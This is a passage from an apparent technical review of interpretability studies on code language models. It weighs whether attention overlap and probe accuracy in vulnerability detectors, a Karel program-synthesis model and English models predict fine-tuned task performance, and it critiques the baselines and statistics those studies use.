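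Anand and colleagues' comparison of models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters raises a more serious problem for the CAT-score. Larger models and fine-tuned models did better on benchmarks, but their attention matched the syntax tree less well. The largest, a version of CodeGen, showed hardly any match in its deeper layers. Anand and colleagues suspect that these models rely on shortcuts and memorised code. The models may instead spread attention to syntax over more heads, which the comparison would miss because it used only the best head in each layer. Either way, someone who chose a model by how closely its attention matches the tree would often choose the weaker one.

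### Risky statements and buggy paths

Finding vulnerabilities in code should depend more on particular parts of the code than summarising it does. In *Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?*, Steenhoek, Sharmin and colleagues (2023) tested whether detectors rely on those parts. They fine-tuned CodeBERT, UniXcoder, CodeT5 and LineVul (a detector built on CodeBERT) on four datasets of C and C++ functions, then compared the tokens that most influenced each model with two kinds of evidence.

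The first kind is "potentially vulnerable statements", where a known type of bug could occur. These include calls that reserve or free memory, string functions such as strcpy, array accesses, uses of pointers, and arithmetic that could overflow. A simple program can find them in the syntax tree. Most are harmless. For example, an array access is safe if the code has checked the index.

A buggy path is more specific, since it is the sequence of statements that leads to a bug. If a program reserves ten places for a buffer and later writes beyond them, the risky statement is the write, but the path also includes the line that set the buffer's size. Steenhoek and colleagues took their paths from Infer, a tool that analyses code without running it. Only one of the datasets, D2A, includes these paths.

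The overlap score compares the tokens in the risky statements with the same number of tokens from the top of the model's ranking. It is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For example, if 20 tokens are risky and 6 of them are in the model's top 20, the overlap is 6/34, or 18%.

They ranked the tokens in three ways:

- by the average result of four tools that estimate each token's influence on the output
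- by the attention weights
- by an "interaction matrix", which estimates where the model's attention is likely to move next

The median overlap with risky statements was between 10% and 20% with the first two methods and about 10% at most with the third. Some individual heads reached 40% or 50%. Median overlap with buggy paths was below 7% with every method, even though D2A's labels for buggy functions are based on those paths.

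The figures for risky statements may be close to chance. If a quarter of a function's tokens are in risky statements, a random ranking would give an overlap of about 0.25/1.75, or 14%. Steenhoek and colleagues report how many risky statements the functions contain but not what share of the tokens those statements make up, so readers can't calculate the chance level for each dataset.

### Why the link across datasets is weak

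Steenhoek and colleagues concluded that "better-performing models aligned better" with risky statements, but most of the evidence comes from comparing the same model on different datasets. Overlap and F1, the usual score for vulnerability detection, were both higher on D2A and Devign. F1 combines the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable with the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags.

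F1 also depends heavily on how common vulnerable functions are. If they make up a share p of the data, a program that flagged every function would get an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). The table compares that baseline with the four models' scores.

| Dataset | Vulnerable (%) | Risky statements per vulnerable function | Risky statements per other function | F1 from flagging everything | F1 of the four models |
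|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2A | 53.35 | 111.1 | 111.4 | 69.6 | 57.2–68.2 |
| Devign | 45.61 | 103.6 | 85.8 | 62.6 | 54.2–58.8 |
| ReVeal | 9.85 | 85.5 | 27.4 | 17.9 | 40.5–42.9 |
| Big-Vul | 5.78 | 146.2 | 50.3 | 10.9 | 39.5–40.7 |

On D2A and Devign, where F1 was highest, all four models scored lower than a baseline that flags everything as vulnerable. On ReVeal and Big-Vul, they scored at least twice as high as the baseline. By this comparison, the models learned the most on Big-Vul, where their attention overlapped least with risky statements.

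Class imbalance could lower overlap as well. Steenhoek and colleagues suggest that when buggy examples are rare, a model has less chance to learn which features matter. The number of risky statements may also affect overlap. An average function in D2A or Devign has far more of them than one in ReVeal or Big-Vul, so even a random ranking would overlap more, unless the functions are correspondingly longer. The same differences between datasets could therefore raise both F1 and overlap without either affecting the other.

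### Pointing the models at risky code

Steenhoek and colleagues then tried to increase the overlap by changing the input in two ways, to see whether F1 rose with it. "Mark" puts special tokens before and after each token in a risky statement. "Prepend" copies up to 100 tokens of the risky statements to the front of the function. They fine-tuned every model again on each version.

Prepend worked better. The table shows F1 before and after it.

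| Model | D2A | Devign | Big-Vul | ReVeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 66.76 → 67.04 | 56.90 → 53.46 | 40.65 → 38.14 | 42.69 → 43.66 |
| UniXcoder | 57.19 → 66.76 | 56.81 → 62.04 | 39.55 → 39.12 | 40.53 → 42.67 |
| CodeT5 | 57.33 → 65.68 | 58.79 → 60.53 | 40.20 → 40.96 | 40.56 → 43.88 |
| LineVul | 68.22 → 67.69 | 54.15 → 58.66 | 39.46 → 36.44 | 42.92 → 45.45 |

F1 rose in 11 of the 16 cases, by as much as 9.57 points, and the average change across all 16 was a gain of 1.8 points. If F1 were equally likely to rise or fall in each case, it would rise in at least 11 about one time in ten. Mark improved only 7 cases, and it lowered CodeT5's F1 on Devign from 58.79 to 4.67.

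Overlap, by contrast, rose for every model on every dataset. The mean increase was 36% to 111% with the influence tools and 51% to 232% with attention. But raising overlap was not enough to improve detection. The clearest example is CodeBERT on Devign, where overlap rose while F1 fell by 3.4 points.

Relying on risky code could still help, despite the drop. Copies at the front can push other code past the models' 512-token limit, and losing that code may have hurt CodeBERT more than the copies helped.

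Another problem with the overlap figures is that Steenhoek and colleagues counted the copied tokens as risky too, which can raise the score even if the model pays no more attention to risky code. In a function of 400 tokens, 100 of them risky, a random ranking would overlap with the risky tokens by about 14%. After copying, 200 of the 500 tokens are risky, and a random ranking would overlap by 25%. That is a 75% increase with no change in the model, as large as many of the reported increases.

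The 11 improvements don't show that greater overlap caused better detection either, because the copies also give the model new information about which statements a simple analysis flags as risky. That information may help the model however it distributes its attention. A cleaner test would change only the attention. Steenhoek and colleagues tried something like this by giving risky statements larger attention weights, but they could not improve performance this way. Overlap with buggy paths even fell after Prepend, so Prepend did not direct the models' attention to the fuller explanation of a bug.

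### A 2025 follow-up with known vulnerable lines

A risky statement may have nothing to do with the actual vulnerability. Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, used the lines that Big-Vul labels as vulnerable. They trained CodeBERT, LineVul and a small CodeT5 on each of three datasets and tested them all on Big-Vul.

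Their overlap score uses each line's relevance, on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of a list of top tokens. Relevance assigned to lines that aren't vulnerable lowers the score. In a function of ten lines with one vulnerable line, a detector that gave that line a relevance of 1 and the other nine 0.3 each would score 1/3.7, or 0.27.

Even so, the overlap was low. The table shows it for the three detectors trained on Big-Vul itself, measured in four ways. The last two columns use methods that estimate each token's effect on the output.

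| Detector | F1 | First-layer attention | Last-layer attention | Relevance propagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.078 |

LineVul and CodeT5 have more than twice CodeBERT's F1 but almost the same overlap. With last-layer attention, overlap increases slightly with F1 (a Spearman correlation of 1), but with either method in the last two columns, it decreases slightly (−1). Across all the usable detectors, Pintore and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between F1 and overlap (about −0.61).

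The overlap is low partly because 426 of the vulnerable test functions were too long for the models, so the vulnerable line may sometimes have been cut off. Formatting may also partly explain the high F1 scores. LineVul is built on CodeBERT, and when Steenhoek and colleagues standardised the spacing in all the code, both models scored about 40 on Big-Vul. LineVul's much higher score here may come partly from spacing that differs between vulnerable and safe functions.

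In one test case, a CodeBERT detector trained on Devign correctly flagged a function in which strcpy could write past the end of a buffer. The strcpy line had little influence on the result compared with other lines, including a call to memcpy, which also copies memory. Memcpy occurs 766 times in the vulnerable functions in the training data, while strcpy appears in only 36 of those functions. Pintore and colleagues think the detector may have learned to associate memcpy with vulnerabilities, which would make its answer correct for the wrong reason.

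## Probing for program states while a model learns to write programs

Comparisons between finished models include few models, and those models differ in design and training data. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, avoided both problems by following a single model through its training. At regular intervals, they measured how well a probe could recover a program's state from the model's vectors and how often the model wrote correct programs. In the second half of training, the two scores rose almost in step.

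### A robot on a grid

Karel is a teaching language from the 1970s in which a program steers a robot around a grid. Jin and Rinard used 8-by-8 grids with obstacles and markers, and kept only five instructions: move, turn right, turn left, put down a marker and pick one up. They left out loops and conditionals, so every program is a list of instructions that run once, in order.

They generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 instructions and ran each on five random starting grids. Each training example contains the five starting grids and five final grids as text, followed by the program. The model has 350 million parameters and the same design as CodeGen. It started from random weights and learned only to predict the next token. The training data included no grids from the middle of a run.

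The end task is program synthesis. The model gets five new pairs of grids and has to write a program that turns each starting grid into its final grid. Any program that works on all five counts as correct.

### What the probe has to recover

Suppose the robot starts in the middle of the grid facing east, and the only obstacle nearby is one step east and one step south of it. The model writes "move, turn right, move".

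| After | Position | Facing | Obstacle ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | Start | East | No |
| move | 1 east | East | No |
| turn right | 1 east | South | Yes |
| move | 1 east | South | Yes |

The last instruction does nothing because the obstacle is in the way, so counting the moves would give the wrong position.

For each instruction the model writes, Jin and Rinard average the model's vectors over all layers and train probes to predict the three features in the table. They use a linear probe and two small neural networks, with one and two hidden layers. They take the vectors from just before the instruction appears in the text, so even the "current" state depends on an instruction the model has not yet written.

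Their summary score, semantic content, is the geometric mean of the three accuracies:

semantic content = (direction × position × obstacle)^(1/3)

At the end of training, the linear probe's accuracy after a program's first instruction was 46.7% for direction, 85.0% for position and 73.7% for obstacles. The geometric mean is 66.4%, slightly below the ordinary average of 68.5% because the three accuracies differ.

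The 85.0% is less impressive than it looks, because always guessing "the robot hasn't moved" after one instruction would be right at least 80% of the time if all five instructions were equally common.

### Three phases of training

Jin and Rinard divide the training run into three phases.

| Phase | Part of training | Programs written | Correct programs | Semantic content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | First 50% | Very repetitive | About 10% | Very noisy |
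| Syntax acquisition | 50–75% | Increasingly varied | 10% → 25% | Reaches its minimum |
| Semantics acquisition | 75–100% | Steadily varied | 25% → 92.4% | Rises steadily |

They took a snapshot of the model every 4,000 steps, or about 5% of training, and trained new probes on each one. Over the second half of training, a straight-line fit between semantic content and the share of correct programs had an R-squared of 0.904 for the linear probe, 0.886 for the network with one hidden layer and 0.821 for the network with two. The network with two hidden layers had the loosest fit even though its final semantic content was the highest, at 82.3%, compared with 79.1% for the network with one and 63.2% for the linear probe.

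The model could not have memorised all these states. Its training programs had at least six instructions, so it never saw the grid that results from a shorter program. The larger network still identified the robot's position 74.9% of the time after five instructions. Some memorisation seems to help, since the linear probe's accuracy for direction rises from 51.5% after five instructions to 59.9% after six.

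### States that the program has not reached

Jin and Rinard also trained probes to predict the robot's state one and two instructions ahead. They compared the results with a baseline that uses the true current state as its prediction.

| Method | Current state (%) | One ahead (%) | Two ahead (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
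| Baseline | 100.0 | 83.9 | 75.6 |

Only one of the six forecasts beats the baseline, and only by 1.7 points. But the baseline is given the exact current state. A probe that recovered 82.3% of current states and copied them forward would score about 0.823 × 75.6, or 62%, apart from lucky hits. So the larger network's 77.3% suggests that the vectors contain some information about what the model will write next.

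Part of that may come from the prompt, which shows where the robot has to end up. When Jin and Rinard blanked out the final grids, the larger network's score for two instructions ahead fell to 53.9%. That test also forced the model to follow a random program it could not have predicted, so it doesn't isolate the effect of removing the grids.

### Changing what the instructions mean

If the vectors held only the starting grid and a list of instructions, a sufficiently powerful probe could learn to run the program itself. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis, and they tested it as follows:

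1. Keep the trained model, the programs it wrote and the vectors it produced.
2. Give the instructions new meanings. The "flip" version swaps left and right turns. In the "adversarial" version, "move" turns the robot left, "turn right" moves it forward, "turn left" turns it right, and the two marker instructions also turn it.
3. Run every program again from the same starting grid with the new meanings, and record the new states.
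4. Train a new probe to predict the new states from the old vectors.
5. Compare its score with that of the original probe.

The program traced above now has three different histories.

| After | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| move | 1 east, facing east | 1 east, facing east | Start, facing north |
| turn right | 1 east, facing south | 1 east, facing north | 1 north, facing north |
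| move | 1 east, facing south | 1 east and 1 north, facing north | 1 north, facing west |

If the vectors contain only a list of instructions, a probe should learn all of these columns about equally well. If they contain the robot's actual states, the first column should be easiest to learn.

| Probe | Original (%) | Flip (%) | Adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
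| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did best on the original meanings, so Jin and Rinard rejected the hypothesis that the vectors record only syntax. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the 82.3% comes from the model. The larger network lost only 1.7 points on the flip version. It may be computing much of the answer itself, or the conversion may be easy, since swapping left and right usually just mirrors the robot's path.

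In a follow-up, *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) found two flaws in this design. The marker instructions originally had no effect on position or direction, so making them turn the robot may have made the adversarial version harder for any probe. The model had also been given the final grids, which contain information about what the instructions really do. They repeated the experiment with random programs, hid the final grids and reassigned only the move and turn instructions. The probe still did better with the original meanings, although swapping just left and right now made no clear difference.

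The follow-up also shows that raw probe scores can rank a model's abilities in the wrong order. With the larger network, the raw score was about 58% for states at depths the model had never seen as final grids, and about 51% for states at depths it had seen. After subtracting the score for the altered meanings, the order reversed, with about 7 points for the unseen depths and 15 for the seen ones.

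### Two curves that rise together

An R-squared of 0.904 is weaker evidence that probes predict performance than it sounds, because almost any two measures that improve during training will be correlated. Suppose a model gets 10, 12, 15, 20, 25, 45, 65, 82 and 92% of programs right at nine successive snapshots. These figures are invented but roughly match the phases above. A straight-line fit of these scores against the snapshot number, from 1 to 9, has an R-squared of 0.91, so knowing how long the model had trained would be as useful as the best probe.

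Jin and Rinard's own control suggests the same problem. For the two neural-network probes, semantic content under the *flip* meanings fits the share of correct programs slightly better than semantic content under the real meanings.

| Probe | R-squared, original | R-squared, flip | R-squared, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.904 | 0.527 | 0.004 |
| One hidden layer | 0.886 | 0.903 | 0.447 |
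| Two hidden layers | 0.821 | 0.843 | 0.681 |

The scores for the real and mirrored states may both rise as the model improves partly because a probe can convert the real states into mirrored ones. The linear probe is more selective, since its fit almost disappears under the adversarial meanings, which a general upward trend would not explain. Its lead over the flip version also grew with the share of correct programs, with an R-squared of 0.869. I think this is the best evidence in the study for a specific link, but it comes from one training run.

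The p-values that Jin and Rinard report imply that they used nine snapshots from the second half of training. The usual formula treats these as independent observations, but each snapshot is the previous one with a little more training, so the p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. A better test would check whether larger jumps in the probe score between snapshots come with larger jumps in correct programs. It would be better still to train several models and check whether those with higher probe scores halfway through training end up writing better programs.

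The choice of the second half of training also matters. About 20% of the way through training, the model answered every request with nine "pick up marker" instructions. The robot never moves in such a program, so the probe's task was trivial even though the model was nearly useless. Semantic content then fell to its minimum during the syntax phase, while the share of correct programs rose from 10% to 25%. Anyone forecasting from the probe at that point would have expected the model to get worse.

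The probe's test changes as the model learns, because the probe reads vectors from whatever programs the model writes. Later in training, those programs became shorter on average than the reference programs. Shorter programs are easier for the larger network, whose accuracy for position falls from 93.3% after one instruction to 62.9% after eight. But length can't explain the whole rise, because the lead over the altered meanings also grew when Jin and Rinard compared states at the same depth.

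The study shows that a model trained only to predict the next token can learn to represent program states it has never seen, and that these states become easier to recover as the model gets better at writing programs. It doesn't establish that the model relies on them. Rinard told MIT News, in *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, that the experiments "are not designed to answer this next question".

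Karel without loops or branches is also a favourable case for probing. Each instruction runs once and produces one state, whereas a line inside a Python loop may run a thousand times with different values. The probe measures something very close to the task, because it is hard to steer a robot to a given square without keeping track of where it is.

### Tests closer to real programming languages

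No one appears to have repeated the full experiment, with probes and program-writing scores at each stage of training, on a real programming language. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) came fairly close in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, using a small model and Python-like programs of assignments such as "a = 3" and "b = a". The model had to give the value of one variable, sometimes by following a chain of up to four assignments.

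This model also learned in three phases. Its accuracy started at about 12%, jumped to 56%, and finally exceeded 99.9%. Swapping parts of its internal vectors between programs changed its answers in the expected way, so the finished model uses the values it tracks. But the first jump came from a shortcut, answering with the number on the first or second line. A probe for variable tracking could easily have missed that improvement, because the model had not learned to follow the assignments.

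Probe accuracy and task performance can also diverge while larger models train. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested whether models could remember which item a prompt had paired with which name. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, probe accuracy rose from 26.1% to 97.2% during pretraining, but the model's accuracy reached only 61.0%. In a version of Olmo 3 trained on coding problems by reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps. The accuracy of a probe refitted at each stage showed no clear trend, although in a related measurement it fell from 86.4% to 79.2%.

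Ravulapalli and Chadha also probed four fully trained code models for the final value of a variable in real Python solutions. The models gave the right value 70% to 75% of the time, but the probe did no better than picking at random from the values in the prompt. On a different set of Python programs, probes could often recover values that the models got wrong. A weak probe result can therefore reflect the test's design more than the model's ability.

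Probe results and task performance also diverged on short Python programs with function calls. In *From Brewing to Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues increased the call depth from one to three. The share of programs for which Qwen2.5-Coder-7B formed a usable answer and then gave it fell from 61.1% to 2.5%, but a linear probe could first decode the correct answer at about the same layer as before.

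Repeating Jin and Rinard's experiment with newer models would be difficult because some of them were trained on intermediate states. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) describes one such model, Code World Model, which its developers trained on a large number of Python execution traces. Finding program states in its vectors would not show that it had learned them from ordinary code.

Probes can also recover information from models working on whole repositories. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, recorded 22,714 runs by two coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. They trained linear probes to tell whether the code at each step would pass the project's tests. The best probe had an AUC of 0.83, meaning it scored a passing case above a failing one 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate test with one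 of the agents, probes could predict the result of edits about 25 steps ahead, but at that distance the AUC was only about 0.55 on Verified and 0.65 on Pro.

These probes come closer to item-level prediction than Jin and Rinard's, but they are trained directly to predict whether the code passes, so they don't show that a narrower skill predicts success. They may also pick up simpler clues, such as the results of tests the agent has just run, which are in its context, or signs that a task is easy or hard. The AUC on Pro was still about 0.60 at 50 steps ahead, as one would expect if the probe could partly tell easy tasks from hard ones.

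## Forecasting fine-tuned scores from probe scores in English language models

Another way to test the link is to compare many models at the same stage. Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, probed 25 English language models before fine-tuning and used only the probe scores to estimate how well each would do afterwards. This is the most direct early test of the question Karmakar and Robbes left open, although it doesn't involve code.

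The estimates look accurate, but they warrant caution because Zhu and colleagues reported the best of 95,284 possible combinations of probe scores for each task and made 20 of the 25 models by damaging copies of four others.

### The regression

The end tasks are six yes-or-no tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English tests. Each of the seven probes tests whether a model's vectors show one property of a sentence: its tense, whether its subject is plural, whether its object is plural, how deep its grammatical tree is, whether two neighbouring words have been swapped, whether two clauses have been swapped, or whether a word has been replaced with an odd one. Zhu and colleagues ran each probe on the first token's vector at each of 12 layers, which gives 84 scores per model. They tried seven classifiers, some non-linear, and kept the most accurate.

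With three probe scores, the forecast is:

fine-tuned score = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

Here s₁ to s₃ are one model's probe accuracies. The constant b and the weights w₁ to w₃ are the same for every model, and the regression sets them to minimize the squared errors. A weight can be negative, so a probe can be useful for forecasting even if models that score higher on it do worse after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues don't report the weights, so their results can't show whether better probe scores go with better task scores.

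With only 25 models, a regression can partly fit their scores even from random numbers. They therefore compared each forecast with one made from the same quantity of random numbers:

error reduction = (error with random numbers − error with probe scores) ÷ error with random numbers

On QNLI, forecasts from probe scores had a root-mean-square error of 0.19 percentage points, 81% lower than the error of about 0.98 points for forecasts from random numbers.

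### How accurate the forecasts were

The table shows the best forecast from three probe scores for each task. The random-number errors follow from the other published figures. The last column gives the range for forecasts that used all 12 layers of a single probe.

| GLUE task | What the model must judge | Error, three probe scores (points) | Error, three random numbers (points) | Error reduction (%) | Reduction with a single probe (%) |
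|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | 3.31 | 5.68 | 41.7 | −19.7 to 30.9 |
| MRPC | Are two sentences paraphrases? | 1.49 | 2.84 | 47.6 | 9.5 to 53.2 |
| SST2 | Is a film review positive? | 0.28 | 1.02 | 72.6 | 22.3 to 53.2 |
| COLA | Is a sentence acceptable English? | 0.53 | 2.18 | 75.7 | 44.2 to 78.6 |
| QQP | Do two questions mean the same? | 1.25 | 5.38 | 76.8 | 51.5 to 75.6 |
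| QNLI | Does a text answer a question? | 0.19 | 0.98 | 80.5 | 38.6 to 64.7 |

Single probes were poor predictors of scores on RTE, the textual entailment task. Five of the seven reduced the error by less than 7%, and the probe for plural subjects did worse than random numbers. On the other five tasks, every probe beat random numbers. In one way, these single-probe results are better evidence than the headline figures, because they didn't come from a search through thousands of combinations.

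The random numbers still matter, because a draw that predicts poorly makes a probe look better. The probe for swapped words reduced the error on MRPC by 53.2%, but its random baseline was unusually bad. Against the average baseline for the seven probes, the reduction would be about 39%.

Zhu and colleagues warn that the layers whose probe scores best predict fine-tuned scores don't necessarily contain the most linguistic knowledge. Layer 1 probe scores for tree depth and plural objects explained a significant share of the variation in fine-tuned scores on all six tasks, although the higher layers of such models usually contain more information about syntax. This makes sense, because a probe can't distinguish between models that all score 95% on it.

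Reliable forecasts would save a lot of computing. Fine-tuning a model on all six tasks takes about 30 hours on a GPU, while collecting its 84 probe scores takes about two hours, mostly on a CPU.

### Choosing the best of 95,284 combinations

For each task, Zhu and colleagues tried all 95,284 combinations of three scores from the 84 and reported the largest error reduction. They didn't hold back any models to test the winning combination. They redrew the random baseline's numbers 100 times to see how much it varied, but never searched 84 random columns for the best three.

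In another experiment in the paper, they chose one layer per probe using all the data. They left those results out of later comparisons because the choice had used information from the validation set. The same objection applies to the search for three scores.

The paper says that all errors come from five-fold cross-validation, which fits the regression on four-fifths of the models and measures its error on the rest. But the baseline errors look more like errors on the models used for fitting. Adding random columns improves the fit to those models but should worsen forecasts for unseen ones, and the baseline error falls on all six tasks as random columns are added. On RTE, it falls from about 5.7 points with three columns to about 4.0 with twelve.

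The size of the fall in error also fits this explanation. Averaged over the six tasks, the error with twelve random columns is 78% of the error with three. If the regression were fitted to 25 models and scored on the same 25, the expected figure would be √(12/21), or 76%. The error reductions therefore probably measure how well the regression fits these 25 models, which is much easier than forecasting a new model's score.

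Searching through random columns can reduce the prediction error considerably by luck. With 25 models, the best of 84 random columns will typically have a correlation of about 0.5 with the task scores, which accounts for a quarter of their variation. If the next two columns each account for a quarter of what is left, 0.75³, or 42%, of the variation remains. The error is the square root of that, or 65% of the original spread, compared with about 94% for three random columns chosen without a search. Searching pure noise would therefore reduce the error by about 31% relative to choosing columns without a search, and by somewhat more if the search covered every combination.

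The reductions for RTE and MRPC are not far above that. The other four, of 73% to 81%, are too large for the search alone to explain.

The selected combinations also changed when Zhu and colleagues repeated the search with 400 examples per class for each probe instead of 1,200. Only two of the 18 selected scores (three for each of six tasks) were the same as before, yet the average error reduction hardly changed, from 65.8% to 67.9%. If a particular probe at a particular layer measured a skill that a task requires, it would probably be selected again. It seems more likely that many of the 84 scores carry much the same information, and that small differences determine which three are selected.

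### Twenty damaged copies

Zhu and colleagues used RoBERTa, XLM-RoBERTa, ALBERT, DeBERTa and XLNet. To get more models, they also damaged copies of the first four by training them on scrambled Wikipedia text for 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 steps.

Scrambled text probably lowers both probe scores and fine-tuned scores, so a regression could do well just by estimating how damaged a copy is, much as training time could explain Jin and Rinard's rising curves. But damage can't be the whole explanation, because it lowered the fine-tuned scores most on RTE and MRPC, where the forecasts were least accurate.

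A bigger problem may be that the copies belong to families. On QQP, RoBERTa and its copies all scored above 90%, while most of the other models scored around 80%. A forecast based only on whether a model belonged to the RoBERTa family would account for roughly half of the variation in QQP scores, without measuring any skill that the task requires.

Zhu and colleagues checked whether three probe scores could identify a model's family. The best combination was right 8% of the time, compared with 24% for always answering "RoBERTa". They concluded that the copies were distinct enough from one another.

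I think this result points to a flaw in the check. Random guessing among five families would be right about 20% of the time, and the best of 95,284 attempts should do much better. The models may have been listed by family and split in that order, in which case the classifier would have to identify RoBERTa copies, for example, after training on almost none.

A more informative test would leave out a whole family, fit the regression to the others and forecast the missing scores. A regression that uses only the family and the number of damaging steps would also be a useful control. If it forecast as well as the probe scores, the probes would add nothing to the forecast. The study also has only five undamaged models, which are the kind someone choosing a model would consider.

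### Whether the link holds for other models

Earlier work on English suggests that the link between probe scores and task scores depends on which models researchers compare. *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) used a set of probes, including the seven above, to test more than 40 ways of turning a sentence into a vector. Scores on the probe for which words a sentence contains correlated positively with scores on every end task, while scores on the probe for sentence length correlated negatively with scores on most of them.

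Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019), in *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings*, found nearly the opposite in published results for 11 other methods. Sentence length had the highest average correlation with the end tasks, 0.83, and word content had the lowest, 0.04. The difference may be partly because the earlier study compared methods with similar designs. Someone who used one set of models to choose a probe would have chosen badly for the other set.

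In *Sort by Structure*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022) ran a simpler test with undamaged models. They used a linear probe to recover the grammatical links between words, then trained a full parser on each model to do the same. Across 46 pairings of a model with a language, the probe picked the better of two 79% of the time. They chose their one probe in advance, so no search over probes inflated the result. Some of the success may come from differences between the languages, since the probe also predicted which of the nine were harder to parse.

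The exception was RemBERT, a multilingual model that the probe consistently ranked low but that produced the best parser for four of the nine languages after full fine-tuning. To check whether the linear probe had missed something, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trained a more powerful parser on the frozen models. RemBERT still did badly, scoring 56 on English compared with 74 for multilingual BERT, so most of its improvement must have come during fine-tuning. Without RemBERT, the probe picked the better model 89% of the time, but nobody would have known to exclude it beforehand.

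*Evidence > Intuition* (2022) reports a similar weakness in LogME, which scores how well a model's frozen vectors fit the labels of an end task. LogME's forecasts were noticeably less accurate when the whole model was fine-tuned, so even a measure based on the task's own labels can fail to reflect what a model gains from fine-tuning.

### What would change with code models

No one appears to have run this experiment on code models with diagnostic probes. Yu and colleagues make forecasts from base code models, but with a different kind of probe.

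The closest work is *How to Select Pre-Trained Code Models for Reuse?* by Bi, Wan and colleagues (2025). They trained simple classifiers on the frozen vectors of 100 code models, ranked the models by the classifiers' results, and then fine-tuned all 100 to see which performed best. One of their tasks was vulnerability detection, on the same C functions that Lu and colleagues used for defect detection.

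The table shows how good the best model in each shortlist was, where 0 is the worst of the 100 models and 1 is the best.

| How the shortlist was chosen | One model | Five models | Ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on frozen vectors | 0.32 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Largest models | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Most training data | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The linear classifier was useful for shortlisting models but poor at picking a single one. Bi and colleagues say that performance "seems random" when the methods can choose only one model. Some of this randomness is unavoidable, because choosing the best model improves results by at most about 5%, and scores on this test set are noisy.

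These classifiers learned from the end task's own labels, vulnerable or not, so they were a low-compute version of the task itself. Their results don't show whether knowledge of nesting or data flow predicts task performance. *Coding-PTMs* doesn't show this either, because it recommends models for vulnerability detection from 13 general statistics of their vectors.

A version with diagnostic probes could use the retrained models from *Comparing the Pre-trained Models of Source Code by Re-pre-training* (2026) instead of damaged copies. Those models' end-task scores also suggest that forecasts might fail across models with different designs. A version of CodeGPT beat every encoder-only model on defect detection, even though CodeGPT did very poorly on Karmakar and Robbes's probes.

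The search problem would get worse with a larger suite. INSPECT's 15 probes at 12 layers would give 180 scores and 955,860 possible combinations of three scores, so researchers would need to choose the probes before looking at the end-task scores. They would also need to test more than one programming language. *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages* (2020) found that the correlations between probes and end tasks differed between English, Russian, Turkish and Georgian, so a forecast that works for Java might not work for C.

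How well a model writes code may be harder to forecast than how well it classifies code. Zhu and colleagues expected their approach to extend to tasks such as translation but didn't test this. In *What you can cram into a single vector*, most probe scores levelled off early in the training of translation models, but the translations kept improving. If code models behave the same way, probe scores could fail to reflect much of the improvement in the programs those models write.

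## Information that a model encodes but does not use

The main objection to using probe scores to predict task performance is that a probe only tests whether a classifier can extract information from a model's vectors, and the model may not use that information. If a bug detector encodes nesting depth but doesn't use it, encoding it more accurately won't help the detector find bugs. Researchers studying natural language developed this argument around 2020, and recent experiments have extended it to code.

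### Probing for a property that can't help

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models on data in which a property could not help with the task, then probed the models for that property. The task was to judge whether one English sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To make tense useless, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. They built similar sets with only singular subjects and with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same model designs on equally large samples in which the property varied.

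They then froze each model and trained a small neural network, the probe, to detect the property in new sentences. The words that reveal the property in the probe's test sentences did not appear in its training sentences, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising them. Blind guessing scores 50%. The table shows the results for one model design, a recurrent network that averages its vectors over the sentence.

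| Word vectors at the start of training | Property | Probe accuracy, property varied (%) | Probe accuracy, property constant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Pretrained | Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Pretrained | Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| Random | Tense | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Random | Subject number | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Random | Object number | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Probe accuracy was almost the same whether or not the property could help with the task, dropping by at most 2.6 points in any of the four designs. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors, since starting from random vectors lowered the score for tense by about 20 points. A probe on a fine-tuned code model could likewise detect information left over from pretraining that the end task doesn't need.

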